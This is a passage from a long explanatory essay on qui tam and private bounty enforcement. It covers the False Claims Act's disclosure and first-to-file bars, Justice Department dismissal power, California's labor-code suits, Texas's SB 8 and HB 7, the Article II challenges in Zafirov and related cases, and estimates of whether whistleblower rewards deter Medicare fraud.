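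Congress sided with Jackson later that year and went further. It told courts to dismiss any qui tam suit based on information the government already had, even if the relator had supplied it. Wisconsin, for example, uncovered Medicaid fraud by a psychiatrist and reported it to federal officials, as federal law required. When the state sued as a relator, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in *United States ex rel. Wisconsin v. Dean* (1984) because the government already knew about the fraud.

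The 1986 reform replaced that rule with the public disclosure bar, which Congress amended in 2010. A court must now dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report, audit or investigation, or a federal hearing in which the government took part. The suit can still proceed if the government opposes dismissal or the relator shows that she is an original source. She qualifies if she gave the government her information before the disclosure, or if she has independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and gave it to the government before suing.

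Suppose a newspaper reports that the boiler company bills for inspections it never carries out. A reader who copies the article into a complaint will lose, but the bookkeeper can still sue because her timesheets and the manager's email add a great deal to the article. Under this test, Marcus's case would probably depend on whether he had found more than the prosecutors.

The bar is harder to apply when the facts are public but nobody has put them together. In *United States ex rel. Springfield Terminal Railway v. Quinn* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington described fraud as a sum, X + Y = Z, where X is what the defendant told the government, Y is the truth, and Z is the conclusion that the defendant committed fraud. The bar applies if X and Y are both public, because anyone can then work out Z. If only X is public, a relator who discovers Y has earned her reward. In the boiler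 case, the invoices are X and the timesheets are Y.

### Duplicate suits

If two employees report the same fraud, the second usually tells the government little it doesn't already know. This is the main reason for the first-to-file bar, which blocks the second suit while the first is pending. The bar also spares the company from defending duplicate suits and prevents relators from fighting over a single reward.

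The disadvantage is that a careless first complaint can block a careful second one. If a colleague of the bookkeeper files a two-page complaint based on office gossip, she cannot sue while his case is open, and she may not know about his case because the court has sealed it. Appeals courts disagree about how detailed the first complaint must be to block others. The Sixth Circuit has held that it must be detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, while the D.C. Circuit has held that it need only give the government enough to investigate.

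The Supreme Court limited this problem in *Kellogg Brown & Root Services v. United States ex rel. Carter* (2015), which held that a suit stops blocking others once a court has dismissed it. The bookkeeper could then file, if the filing deadline had not passed. Requiring the first complaint to be detailed protects careful insiders better, though it weakens the incentive to report quickly.

### The government's power to dismiss

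Neither bar stops a weak suit that is original. The Act relies on the Justice Department to screen out such suits, and the department can ask a court to dismiss a case over the relator's objection.

In 2012 Jesse Polansky, a doctor, sued a company he had worked for that helped hospitals bill Medicare, accusing it of helping them overcharge. The government declined to join the case. After years of evidence-gathering, it decided that the burdens of the suit outweighed its likely value and asked the court to dismiss it. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts had disagreed about when the government could have such a suit dismissed and what it had to show.

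In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the government can seek dismissal of a qui tam suit at any stage, provided it has joined the case by then, and that judges should apply the ordinary rule for plaintiffs who drop their own suits. Judges must give the relator a chance to be heard and may consider what he has already spent, but the Court expected the government to succeed in all but the most exceptional cases. Justice Thomas dissented, partly because he doubted that qui tam suits are constitutional.

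The government can also use this power to end suits that have merit but that it doesn't want. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) cites a California case in which the government ended a suit against a citrus packing house because the litigation would have obstructed Agriculture Department policy. A legislature that authorizes private suits because it distrusts officials should hesitate to give those officials such broad power.

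For decades the Justice Department rarely used its power to dismiss qui tam suits. That changed in January 2018, when Michael Granston, who ran its civil fraud section, sent its lawyers a memo listing reasons to seek dismissal, including lack of merit, duplication of an existing government investigation, interference with an agency's programmes and the cost to the government of a case it had not joined. The department later added the policy to its manual.

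The department soon applied the policy to a new kind of relator, companies that an investment group had set up to file eleven similar suits. The suits accused drug manufacturers of giving doctors illegal benefits, such as free nursing support for patients. The department moved to dismiss one of the suits. The trial judge refused, but the Seventh Circuit ordered the dismissal in *United States ex rel. CIMZNHCA v. UCB* (2020).

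### How the department chooses cases

Engstrom's study is the most detailed account of how this gatekeeper behaved before the 2018 policy. He used freedom-of-information requests and court dockets to collect data on more than 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011. He also studied 460 randomly chosen cases closely and interviewed about two dozen lawyers and officials.

He found no government dismissals among the 460 cases. A search of the full set of dockets found only 30 dismissals, nearly all based on bars such as first-to-file or on the need to protect national secrets. Relators often give up when they learn that the government will not join, which gave the department an informal substitute for dismissal. About 60 percent of the sampled cases the government declined to join ended without further litigation, but defendants had to keep fighting the other 40 percent.

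As in Mayrell's data, the department joined about a quarter of cases, but the yearly rate ranged from 18 to 34 percent once the system had matured. The cases it joined brought in roughly $24 billion, or 94 percent of the money recovered.

To find out what influenced the department's choices, Engstrom estimated how the chance of intervention changed with each feature of a case while holding the others constant.

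| Feature of the case | Change in the chance that the government joins |
| --- | --- |
| A defendant among the 100 largest American companies | 7 percentage points lower |
| A defendant among the top 50 defence contractors | 8 points lower |
| A relator who has filed before | 10 points lower |
| A law firm with at least ten earlier qui tam cases | 9 points higher |
| A court where the government could veto private settlements only if it had joined | 14 points higher |
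| A Democratic president when the government decided | No significant change |

The lower rates for large companies could mean that officials avoid powerful opponents, or that relators bring weaker cases against companies with more money. Engstrom doubts that weaker cases fully explain the gap, but he could not observe the strength of a case directly. His data also exclude about 3,000 suits that were still under seal.

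In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's veto over settlements in cases it had not joined. The government then began joining more cases there, apparently to stop relators and defendants from making private deals at the public's expense.

Engstrom found little sign of partisanship. Senators and relators' lawyers had accused the George W. Bush administration of burying cases about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the defence cases decided in its last two years, it joined one of the eight connected to the wars and a quarter of the others. The Obama administration inherited eleven war cases that had been under investigation for more than 1,000 days, and joined four. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and complicated cases take longer to investigate.

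The department joins more often when the relator has an experienced law firm, which looks like a poor use of scarce staff because those firms need the least help. Engstrom suggests that the Act encourages this, because the relator's share is larger in declined cases, so leaving a strong case to a capable firm costs the Treasury money. He also suggests making the department share liability for the legal fees of defendants who win cases it declined to join, which would give it a reason to dismiss weak cases. But it might then also dismiss difficult cases that deserved a hearing.

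His results give judges good reason not to treat the government's refusal to join as proof that a case is weak. The department seems able to tell good cases from bad, but its staffing and the defendant's identity also affect its decisions.

### Outsiders who search public data

The Justice Department counted about 710 qui tam filings in fiscal year 2023, 979 in 2024 and 1,297 in 2025. If the department is right that data miners filed more than 45 percent of the 2,276 suits in 2024 and 2025, everyone else filed at most about 625 a year on average, fewer than the total for 2023. Data miners appear to account for most of the rise, unless they were already filing a large share of the suits in 2023.

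Artificial intelligence may have helped outsiders search records and write complaints, but the estimate sorts relators by where they found their information, so it does not measure how many used AI. If easier drafting were the main cause, complaints from insiders should have risen too, and these figures show little sign of that. The supply of data is a more likely cause. During the pandemic, for example, the government published details of millions of business loans, which outsiders could compare with company records to find borrowers who did not qualify.

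"Professional" relators, who sue repeatedly, had already brought nearly a fifth of the suits in Engstrom's data, according to Stanford Law School's account of his research. They also appeared to recover more money for the government than people who sued only once, which weakens the case for excluding them. But that finding predates the recent surge and may not hold for people who file dozens of complaints from a spreadsheet.

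Statistics can also mislead. In *United States ex rel. Integra Med Analytics v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (2020), a data company accused a hospital group of overbilling because the group used higher-paying diagnosis codes more often than its competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected the complaint because the hospitals could have produced the same figures by following the government's coding advice sooner than others did. A fair filter would require a data miner to provide evidence that rules out the obvious innocent explanation, and would apply the same test to an insider who relied only on numbers.

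### False patent marks

Some reward schemes have given no one effective power to screen claims. Until 2011, federal patent law let anyone sue a company that had marked an unpatented product as patented in order to deceive the public. The fine was up to $500 "for every such offense", and the person who sued kept half. Many courts treated a long production run as one offence, so a challenger could expect at most $250, and few people sued.

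In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* (2009), a dispute over stilts for construction workers, the Federal Circuit held that every falsely marked article was a separate offence. It added that a court could fine as little as a fraction of a penny per article for cheap goods. The trial court later set the fine at $180 for each of 38 pairs of stilts, or $6,840 in total.

Even so, the possible fine for mass-produced goods was now enormous, and challengers filed hundreds of suits in 2010. Many challengers needed only to buy a product, read the patent number and look up when the patent had expired. In *Pequignot v. Solo Cup* (2010), a patent lawyer sued over more than 21 billion cup lids that carried expired patent numbers. At $500 per lid, the fine would have been more than $10 trillion. He lost because the company had not meant to deceive anyone and had followed legal advice to replace its moulds only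 as they wore out.

The *Forest Group* judges had a reasonable argument for rewarding outsiders, since a false patent mark can discourage competitors from making a product and the government rarely sued over one. But an expired patent number on a cup lid deceives few competitors, because they can look it up. The law didn't require complaints to be sealed at first or reviewed by the government, and it allowed suits based on public information, so companies had to defend themselves or pay to settle.

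Congress ended these suits in the patent reform of September 2011. Now only the federal government can seek the fine, although a competitor who has suffered harm can still sue for compensation. Congress also made it lawful to leave an expired patent number on a product the patent once covered, and applied the changes to pending cases. A cap on the total fine would have been milder, but companies would still have had to defend suits over marks that harmed nobody.

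### California's labor-code suits

Since 2004, California's Private Attorneys General Act has let workers sue their employers for penalties on the state's behalf. *The New Qui Tam*, a 2020 law review article, explains that the state's enforcement agencies were so understaffed that employers could "violate the law with impunity". The Act became more important as employers adopted arbitration clauses that ban class actions. California courts have refused to let those clauses take away a worker's right to sue for the state.

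Before suing, a worker must notify California's labor agency, which can investigate the claim itself. But the agency estimated that it had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1 percent of notices, according to a 2016 report by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

The basic penalty is $100 per worker for each pay period. An employer that makes the same payroll error for 100 workers over 26 pay periods owes $260,000, even if the error cost each worker only a few dollars. Under the original Act, the state took 75 percent and the workers shared the remaining $65,000, or $650 each. The employer also paid the workers' lawyers, who often had far more to gain than any worker did.

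Employers qualified a measure for the November 2024 ballot that would have repealed the Act. They withdrew it after business and labour groups agreed on a reform, which the governor signed that July. The reform changed four main features:

- **Smaller penalties for careful employers.** The cap is generally 15 percent of the penalty for employers that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice, and 30 percent for those that do so within 60 days after it. In the example, they would owe at most $39,000 or $78,000.
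- **A closer link between the worker and the claim.** She must generally have suffered each kind of violation she sues over. Before, one violation against her could let her sue over many others.
- **A larger share for workers.** They now receive 35 percent of the penalties.
- **More chances to correct mistakes.** Small employers can use the state agency to fix violations, and larger ones can ask a court for an early review.

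*The New Qui Tam* reports that some lawyers in the field believe the original Act markedly improved compliance. Their belief is weak evidence, but even if they are right, the reform is sensibly designed because it lowers the reward for suing employers who make honest mistakes and keeps most of the pressure on those who ignore the law. It also depends less on the agency reading every notice, although judges will now have to decide what counts as reasonable steps.

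### Bounties for people with no injury

Texas's SB 8, which took effect in September 2021, banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. It barred state officials from enforcing the ban and let almost any private person sue someone who performed or assisted a prohibited abortion. A winning plaintiff receives at least $10,000 per abortion plus legal fees, without having to show personal loss. A winning defendant cannot recover fees under the law. SB 8 also made people who sued to block Texas abortion restrictions, and their lawyers, liable for the other side's fees if they lost.

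Supporters of SB 8 wanted a ban that would operate while the U.S. Supreme Court still recognised a right to abortion. Clinics would normally have sued the officials responsible for enforcing such a law, but SB 8 gave them almost nobody to sue. Opponents mainly objected that the law therefore deterred people from exercising a constitutional right before any court could rule on it. That objection applies to any right, whatever one thinks of abortion.

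The threat of lawsuits was enough to change behaviour. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin counted about half as many abortions in Texas in September 2021 as a year earlier, although hardly anyone had sued. One doctor, Alan Braid, announced that he had broken the ban, and several people sued him. In December 2022 a Texas judge dismissed one of the suits because the plaintiff, a man from Illinois, had suffered no injury.

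HB 7, which took effect in December 2025, applies a similar method to abortion pills. It lets private people seek at least $100,000 from those who make, mail or supply the pills to people in Texas, but they can't sue the women who take them. The woman and her close relatives can keep the full sum. Anyone else keeps 10 percent, and the rest goes to charity. The 10 percent share limits strangers' profit but doesn't reduce what a defendant stands to lose, so the law can deter suppliers as strongly as if strangers kept everything. Supporters see private suits as a way to reach suppliers in states that refuse to cooperate with Texas prosecutors. Those states object that Texas is using private citizens to punish conduct that is legal where the supplier works.

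| Scheme | Who can sue | What the challenger can keep | Who can stop a weak case early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False Claims Act | Almost anyone, subject to the bars | Usually 15–30 percent | Justice Department, through a court |
| False marking before 2011 | Anyone | Half of up to $500 per article | Only a judge |
| California's labor act since 2024 | An affected worker | 35 percent, shared with other workers | State agency in some cases, or a judge |
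| SB 8 | Almost anyone | At least $10,000 | Only a judge |
| HB 7 | Almost anyone | At least $10,000 for a stranger | Only a judge |

### Both parties use private suits

Lawyers and political scientists have long associated private enforcement with Democrats. To test that view, Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, counted how often members of each party sponsored or cosponsored bills that combined a private right to sue with fee awards for winning plaintiffs. Their sample was 857 bills, a random half of all such bills introduced in Congress between 1989 and 2018.

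From 2001 to 2010, Republican support averaged 23 percent of the Democratic level. It rose to 72 percent in 2011–14, and the two parties' support was roughly equal in 2015–18. The growth came largely from bills against abortion, immigration and taxes, and in favour of gun rights and religion. Burbank and Farhang think this happened partly because conservatives believed President Obama would not enforce such laws. Republicans remained much more likely than Democrats to oppose private suits that enforce business regulation.

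Most of these bills never became law, so the data measure what legislators wanted. They also cover fee awards rather than bounties. But opponents can copy a bounty too. In 2022 California passed a law modelled on SB 8 that let private people sue makers and sellers of certain illegal guns for at least $10,000 per weapon. A legislature considering a bounty should therefore ask whether it would accept its opponents using the same rules.

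### Warning signs

A legislature can often see that a scheme is failing from its records, if it requires challengers to report their claims and settlements. Several patterns should prompt a review:

- **Penalties grow much faster than harm.** A legislature can test this before passing the law by calculating what a large company would owe for a trivial mistake repeated a million times.
- **Settlements reflect the cost of defence.** Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of losing $1 million and would spend $200,000 on a trial. It would pay up to $250,000 to settle, and only $50,000 of that reflects the merits. Many quick settlements for similar sums, whatever the evidence, suggest that challengers are selling relief from legal bills.
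- **Filings rise but successful claims do not.** This is a better sign of abuse than a high number of repeat challengers, who may simply be good at finding violations.
- **The gatekeeper rarely reads claims or never stops one.** A power to dismiss does little if the agency has no staff to use it. An agency that mostly stops claims against itself or its allies is an even greater concern.
- **People give up lawful activity.** Few suits may reach court because the threat has already worked, so the legislature has to ask those at risk what they have stopped doing.

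## Constitutional limits on rewarding private challengers in the United States

The company in the boiler case can raise two constitutional objections to the bookkeeper's suit. The first is that she lost nothing through the false invoices. Article III of the U.S. Constitution confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff normally needs standing, which means an injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The second objection is that Article II gives the President the power to carry out federal law, and no official chose her to act for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court answered the first objection in 2000 but has never ruled on the second.

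### Suing over someone else's injury

Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for Vermont's Agency of Natural Resources, accused the agency of overstating the hours its staff spent on federally funded work. If he was right, the federal government had lost money, but Stevens himself had not.

In *Vermont Agency v. Stevens*, Justice Scalia first concluded that the bounty did not give Stevens a sufficient stake for standing. Someone who bets on a lawsuit also profits if the side she backed wins, but the bet does not give her standing, because her winnings would not compensate her for any injury.

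Scalia found a better basis in the law of assignment. The owner of a claim can transfer it to someone else, who can then sue over the owner's injury. He read the False Claims Act as transferring part of the government's damages claim to the relator. In the boiler case, the injury is the government's $1 million loss, and the bookkeeper sues as part-owner of the claim for it. Scalia also found the long history of informer suits "well nigh conclusive" evidence that federal courts could hear them. (Stevens lost anyway, because the Court held that the Act does not let a relator sue a state.)

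One appeals court, the Federal Circuit, extended this reasoning in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) to violations that cost the government nothing. A patent lawyer had sued the clothing retailer Brooks Brothers for selling bow ties marked with expired patent numbers. The court held that breaking a federal law injures the United States as a sovereign, and that Congress had assigned the lawyer part of the government's claim to a fine. The Supreme Court has not endorsed that extension.

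Neither decision would help someone who merely objects to how the government reads its constitution. Suppose Congress offered $150,000 to anyone who persuaded a federal court that an agency had misread the Constitution. A citizen with no other stake would have only a grievance she shares with everyone else, and the Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Coffman* (2007) that a general interest in having the government obey the law is not enough for standing. The reward would not give her standing either, just as a bet on the outcome would not. She also could not take over a claim from the government, because the government is the alleged wrongdoer and has no claim against itself.

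A promise to pay a challenger's lawyer would not give her standing to sue. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot create standing by suing for the cost of bringing the suit.

### The objection from executive power

*Stevens* expressly left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II. Critics of qui tam regard suing on the nation's behalf as an executive function, and they rely on three clauses. The Vesting Clause gives the executive power to the President, so they argue that only he and people acting under him may bring such suits. The Take Care Clause requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, which they say he cannot do without controlling the people who enforce them. The Appointments Clause prescribes how the government must choose its officers, and critics object that relators sue for the government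 without being appointed.

In the Office of Legal Counsel memo *Constitutionality of the Qui Tam Provisions of the False Claims Act* (1989), William Barr, then the Justice Department's chief adviser on constitutional law, told the Attorney General that the provisions conflicted with the separation of powers. The department now defends them in court.

Justice Thomas revived the objection in his 2023 dissent in *Polansky*, a case about the government's power to dismiss relators' suits. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes his view that the provisions had long inhabited "something of a constitutional twilight zone". He relied on *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Court said that the entire executive power belongs to the President alone, and on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which it treated civil suits to vindicate public rights as work for properly appointed officers. According to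 the blog, *Seila Law* and similar decisions have made the case against qui tam much stronger than it was when Barr wrote in 1989.

Justice Thomas dissented alone, but Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett wrote separately that the Court should consider, in an appropriate case, whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are constitutional (Simpson Thacher, *The Constitutionality Of The False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions Remains Uncertain*, 2025). Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas, raised the question again in 2025.

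Defenders give two main answers. TAF (2026), a group that supports whistleblowers, argues in a court brief that relators exercise no government power because they are private people pursuing their own cases. The other answer is that the government keeps enough control, which Judge Carl Stewart (2001) accepted in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital*, writing for the full Fifth Circuit as it upheld qui tam against Take Care and Appointments Clause challenges. Judge Jerry Smith dissented because he thought the Act unconstitutional whenever the government declines to join.

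The government's control over a relator's suit can vary considerably. In *Montcrief*, a later Fifth Circuit case, a relator won a multi-million-dollar verdict without the government and then made legal arguments on appeal that the government did not support. ArentFox Schiff's *Zafirov One Year Later* reports that Judge Duncan used the case to illustrate the constitutional problem.

The other case involved Brook Jackson, who worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She alleged that false trial data had led the government to buy the vaccine. The government first declined to join her suit, then stepped in and had it dismissed, arguing that the suit lacked merit, contradicted public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Don Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal and wrote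 that relators' claims "remain the Government's to control". *Suing the Government in the Government’s Name* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, reports that he also wrote a concurrence doubting that the Act is constitutional.

Li, in *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers*, notes that the Justice Department rarely uses its powers to dismiss cases or block settlements. A President who could end a suit but doesn't is still answerable for that choice, so this weakens the defence of qui tam suits less than it may seem. *Montcrief* raises a harder problem, because the government cannot tell a relator which arguments to make unless it takes over her case.

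### The two *Zafirov* rulings

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, accused her employer and several other companies of using false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join. In 2024 the defendants challenged the Act under all three clauses, and Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle became the first judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

Judge Mizelle ruled only on the Appointments Clause. Under *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), a person is an officer if they exercise significant authority under federal law and occupy a continuing position. Mizelle found significant authority because relators do work similar to that of special prosecutors and the commissioners who enforce election-finance law. She found a continuing position because the "office of relator" existed whether or not anyone held it. She concluded that Zafirov, the relator, had "appointed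 herself" and that the Constitution does not allow this.

On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2026). Judge Branch's opinion for a unanimous court, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), held that relators are not officers because they have no continuing position. She relied mainly on two nineteenth-century Supreme Court cases. One held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when they turned up, perhaps fifty in a year and perhaps none, was not an officer. The other held the same of a merchant whom customs officials chose to value particular imports.

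Branch found that relators resemble them in several ways:

- **Tenure.** A relator's role ends with her case, even if the case lasts for years.
- **Pay.** She receives a share of one recovery, if there is one, and no salary from public funds.
- **Duties.** If she gives up, no other relator takes over her case. Her estate can continue it after her death, but only on her behalf.

The hardest precedent for the relator was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though she was appointed for a single task. Branch answered that independent counsels were on the public payroll and that when one resigned, a successor continued the same work. She also noted that no law mentions an "office of relator".

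The court's reasoning on the Appointments Clause is persuasive, but the court did not decide whether relators exercise executive power, and it sent the Take Care and Vesting Clause arguments back to the trial court. Its reasoning could even help the defendants there. If a relator does exercise executive power, it is harder to explain how she got that power when she holds no office.

The court also left open whether relators' authority is significant. Gorton (2025), in *Eleventh Circuit Hears Argument On False Claims Act Qui Tam Constitutionality*, reports that the judges seemed worried that a private person can decide how officials spend some of their time, because the government must investigate every complaint a relator files.

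### What founding-era practice proves

The first Congress (1789–1791) passed many informer statutes. *Stevens* lists laws that let a private person sue for half the fine when someone failed to file a census return or took sailors to sea without a written contract. Another law gave the informer half of the goods forfeited for unlicensed trade with Native American tribes. Beck describes early statutes against officials, which are especially relevant because they let private people enforce duties inside the executive branch.

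Some of the Constitution's framers sat in that Congress, and George Washington signed its laws. If informer suits had seemed to usurp the President's power, we might expect someone to have objected. Justice John Paul Stevens thought this history settled the Article II question as well as standing. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026) also relies on early practice in a brief it filed for scholars in a current appeal, citing federal decisions from 1802, 1814 and 1818, among others.

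Barr replied in his memo that no amount of historical practice could justify a device that clearly conflicts with the Constitution. Thomas added that the first Congress could make mistakes. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law which that Congress had passed. Thomas also warned against relying too heavily on practices inherited from England, where Parliament was supreme and there was no separate executive branch like the American one.

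Barr's reply assumes that the conflict is clear, which is the point in dispute. When a clause could have more than one meaning, the conduct of the people who first applied it is good evidence of what they thought it allowed. Thomas's points weaken that evidence but do not eliminate it.

A better objection is that most of the early statutes punished narrow offences with modest penalties, whereas the modern False Claims Act covers almost any fraud on federal spending and triples the damages. When the Third Circuit heard arguments, Judge Matey called the history "engaging" but questioned whether it matched the modern Act, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*. On this view, a fixed fine for breach of a specific duty has stronger historical support than the Act does.

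### The cases still to come

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026), the Supreme Court declined on May 18, 2026, to hear a case on whether qui tam is unconstitutional, a refusal that sets no precedent.

The usual 90-day period for asking the Supreme Court to hear *Zafirov* ended on November 30. The defendants do not appear to have filed a petition by early December, although courts can extend the deadline. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, review is less likely because the appeals courts do not disagree and part of the case has returned to the trial court.

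The largest pending case is *Penelow v. Janssen*, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026. Two former sales representatives accused Janssen of illegally promoting HIV drugs, and the government declined to join. A jury put the government's loss at about $120 million. Triple damages and a penalty for each of nearly 160,000 claims brought the total to $1.64 billion. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit sent the case to a special mediator, so a settlement could end it without a ruling. The case was still pending in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

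At the March hearing, Judges Chung and Matey asked why the challengers attacked the qui tam provisions as a whole, rather than only their use in cases the government had declined to join. Striking down the provisions only in those cases might cost the Treasury little, since Engstrom found that nearly all the money came from cases the government joined. But relators could no longer proceed when officials refuse to act.

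Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* also listed a Fifth Circuit appeal, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, as pending after the Eleventh Circuit ruled. The 2001 decision in *Riley* binds the panel that hears the appeal, so only the full court or the Supreme Court can change the circuit's law. Judges Ho, Duncan and Willett have each suggested reconsidering the question.

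### How a designer can lower the risk

The safest course is to pay people who sue in their own names over injuries they have suffered. They have standing without a bounty, and fee-shifting can cover their legal costs. The Center for Constitutional Responsibility (2025) argues in a *Zafirov* brief that private attorneys general violate Article II, but its argument concerns people who litigate on behalf of the United States, which injured plaintiffs don't need to do.

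Rewards for information are also fairly safe. An insider who reports a violation to an agency needs no standing and exercises no executive power, because the agency brings the case. But nothing happens if the agency ignores her.

If Congress wants uninjured people to sue, it should create a government claim that they can share. It could set a fine for individual officials who breach a specific duty and expressly assign part of the fine to the challenger. A duty to publish the reasons for a decision within 30 days would suit this approach much better than a duty to interpret the Constitution correctly. Officials must pay the fine personally, because otherwise the government would be paying itself.

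The challenger's role should stay close to the one the Eleventh Circuit approved, limited to one case at a time, with no salary and no successor. Giving the government broad powers to take over, dismiss or settle the case would help answer the Take Care and Vesting Clause arguments, but it would also let officials end suits against themselves. Congress could give those powers to a body outside the accused agency, but it could not safely make that body independent of the President, because *Seila Law* struck down limits on the President's power to remove the head of an enforcement agency.

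Congress should also specify what happens if a court strikes down part of the scheme. The United States (2025) argued in *Zafirov* that a court could remove limits on the government's control over private suits and leave the rest of the False Claims Act in force. Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments*, which opposes qui tam, expects the Supreme Court to narrow the Act rather than end it. A fallback clause could preserve a reward for a challenger's information even if she loses the right to litigate alone.

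States have more freedom than Congress because Article II does not limit how they divide their own executive power, and their courts do not have to follow Article III. A state can therefore let uninjured people enforce state law in its own courts if its constitution allows it. But a state can have its own standing rules. In Texas, for example, a judge dismissed an SB 8 suit because the plaintiff had suffered no injury.

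## Measuring whether rewards uncover and deter wrongdoing

The constitutional risk a legislature should accept for a bounty depends on what the bounty achieves. Supporters usually quote the annual total of settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act. In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025, that total exceeded $6.8 billion and relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits, both records, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

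The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* divide the money by who started the case and whether the government pursued it.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Since October 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases without a relator | $0.50 billion | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Qui tam cases the government joined | $2.32 billion | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Qui tam cases the government declined | $0.31 billion | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
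| Total | $3.13 billion | $6.89 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Relators' shares of the qui tam money | $0.48 billion | $0.33 billion | $10.0 billion |

The record 2025 total includes a lot of money that nobody has paid. Mondaq's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion In Fiscal Year 2025* attributes about $2.8 billion of the total to three verdicts under appeal. Without them, the total would be about $4.1 billion, less than in four earlier years. Albritton (2026), in *2025 Was A Banner Year For False Claim Act Qui Tam Filings*, calculates that two judgments, against Janssen and CVS Caremark, make up 82.5 percent of the money from declined cases. The remaining $400 million or so is ordinary for recent years.

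The relators' shares roughly indicate how much defendants have paid, because the government pays relators only out of money it has collected. Relators in declined cases received $44.3 million in 2025. If their share was 25 to 30 percent, the government collected about $150 million to $180 million, compared with a reported $2.29 billion. The comparison is inexact because relators may receive their share in a later year than the settlement. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* makes the same point about the total, noting that relators received about 6.2 percent of that year's qui tam recoveries. Since 1986 they have received about 16 percent.

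Declined cases now bring in a larger share of the money recovered, even without the 2025 judgments. Engstrom found that they brought in 6 percent of the money in suits filed up to 2011. In the official figures, they account for 19 percent of qui tam recoveries from 2015 to 2024, and in 2022 they brought in more than the cases the government joined. If a court struck down the Act only for declined cases, the Treasury would therefore lose more than Engstrom's older data suggest.

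Newer figures cover only filings. The Department of Justice had received more than 780 qui tam complaints in fiscal 2026 by the end of April, a pace of over 1,300 a year. Gibson Dunn was unsure whether recoveries would pass $6.8 billion again. *The False Claims Act Works* (2026), published in late October by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, still gave the 2025 total as the latest.

Even a total that counted only money collected would be a poor measure of success, because there would be nothing to recover if the Act deterred every fraud. A rising total can mean that enforcers catch more fraud, that contractors commit more of it, or that a few defendants went to trial and lost. TAF Coalition calculates that qui tam recoveries equal 0.076 percent of all federal spending, but the useful comparison would be with the amount of fraud, which nobody knows.

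### Estimating fraud that never happened

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, tried to measure deterrence directly. He studied Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, because its records show what the government paid for each kind of care before and after a whistleblower sued. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what Medicare would have paid if there had been no suit. Leder-Luis estimated it with a version of the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in out of other spending:

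1. He took the kind of spending that a whistleblower had called fraudulent and added up what Medicare paid for it each month.
2. He collected other kinds of spending that had grown in a similar way but that no whistleblower suit had targeted during the period.
3. He shifted each of them forwards or backwards in time until its growth best matched the disputed spending before the suit. This step is his own addition. Fraud can make spending grow unusually fast, and there may be little else growing at that speed at the same moment.
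4. He gave each one a weight, so that their average followed the disputed spending as closely as possible up to the date of the first suit.
5. He treated the average as a forecast of what would have happened without the suit. The gap between the forecast and actual spending over the next five years was his estimate of deterrence, after a discount of 10 percent a year. If patients could switch to another treatment, he also counted the change in spending on that.

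Suppose monthly spending on a treatment rises from $10 million to $14 million before a suit. Spending on a second treatment rises from $8 million to $12 million, and on a third from $12 million to $16 million, so the average of those two follows the same path as the first. If that average then rises to $18 million while spending on the first treatment falls to $9 million, the estimated saving for that month is $9 million.

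Leder-Luis applied the method to four groups of lawsuits with similar allegations. For the last group, he compared the accused hospitals with randomly chosen hospitals in states with no defendants, because hospital admissions are too broad a category to compare with other kinds of care.

| Allegation | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to collect extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
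| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spine procedure that needed no stay | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted emergency patients who should have been outpatients | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| All four | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion |

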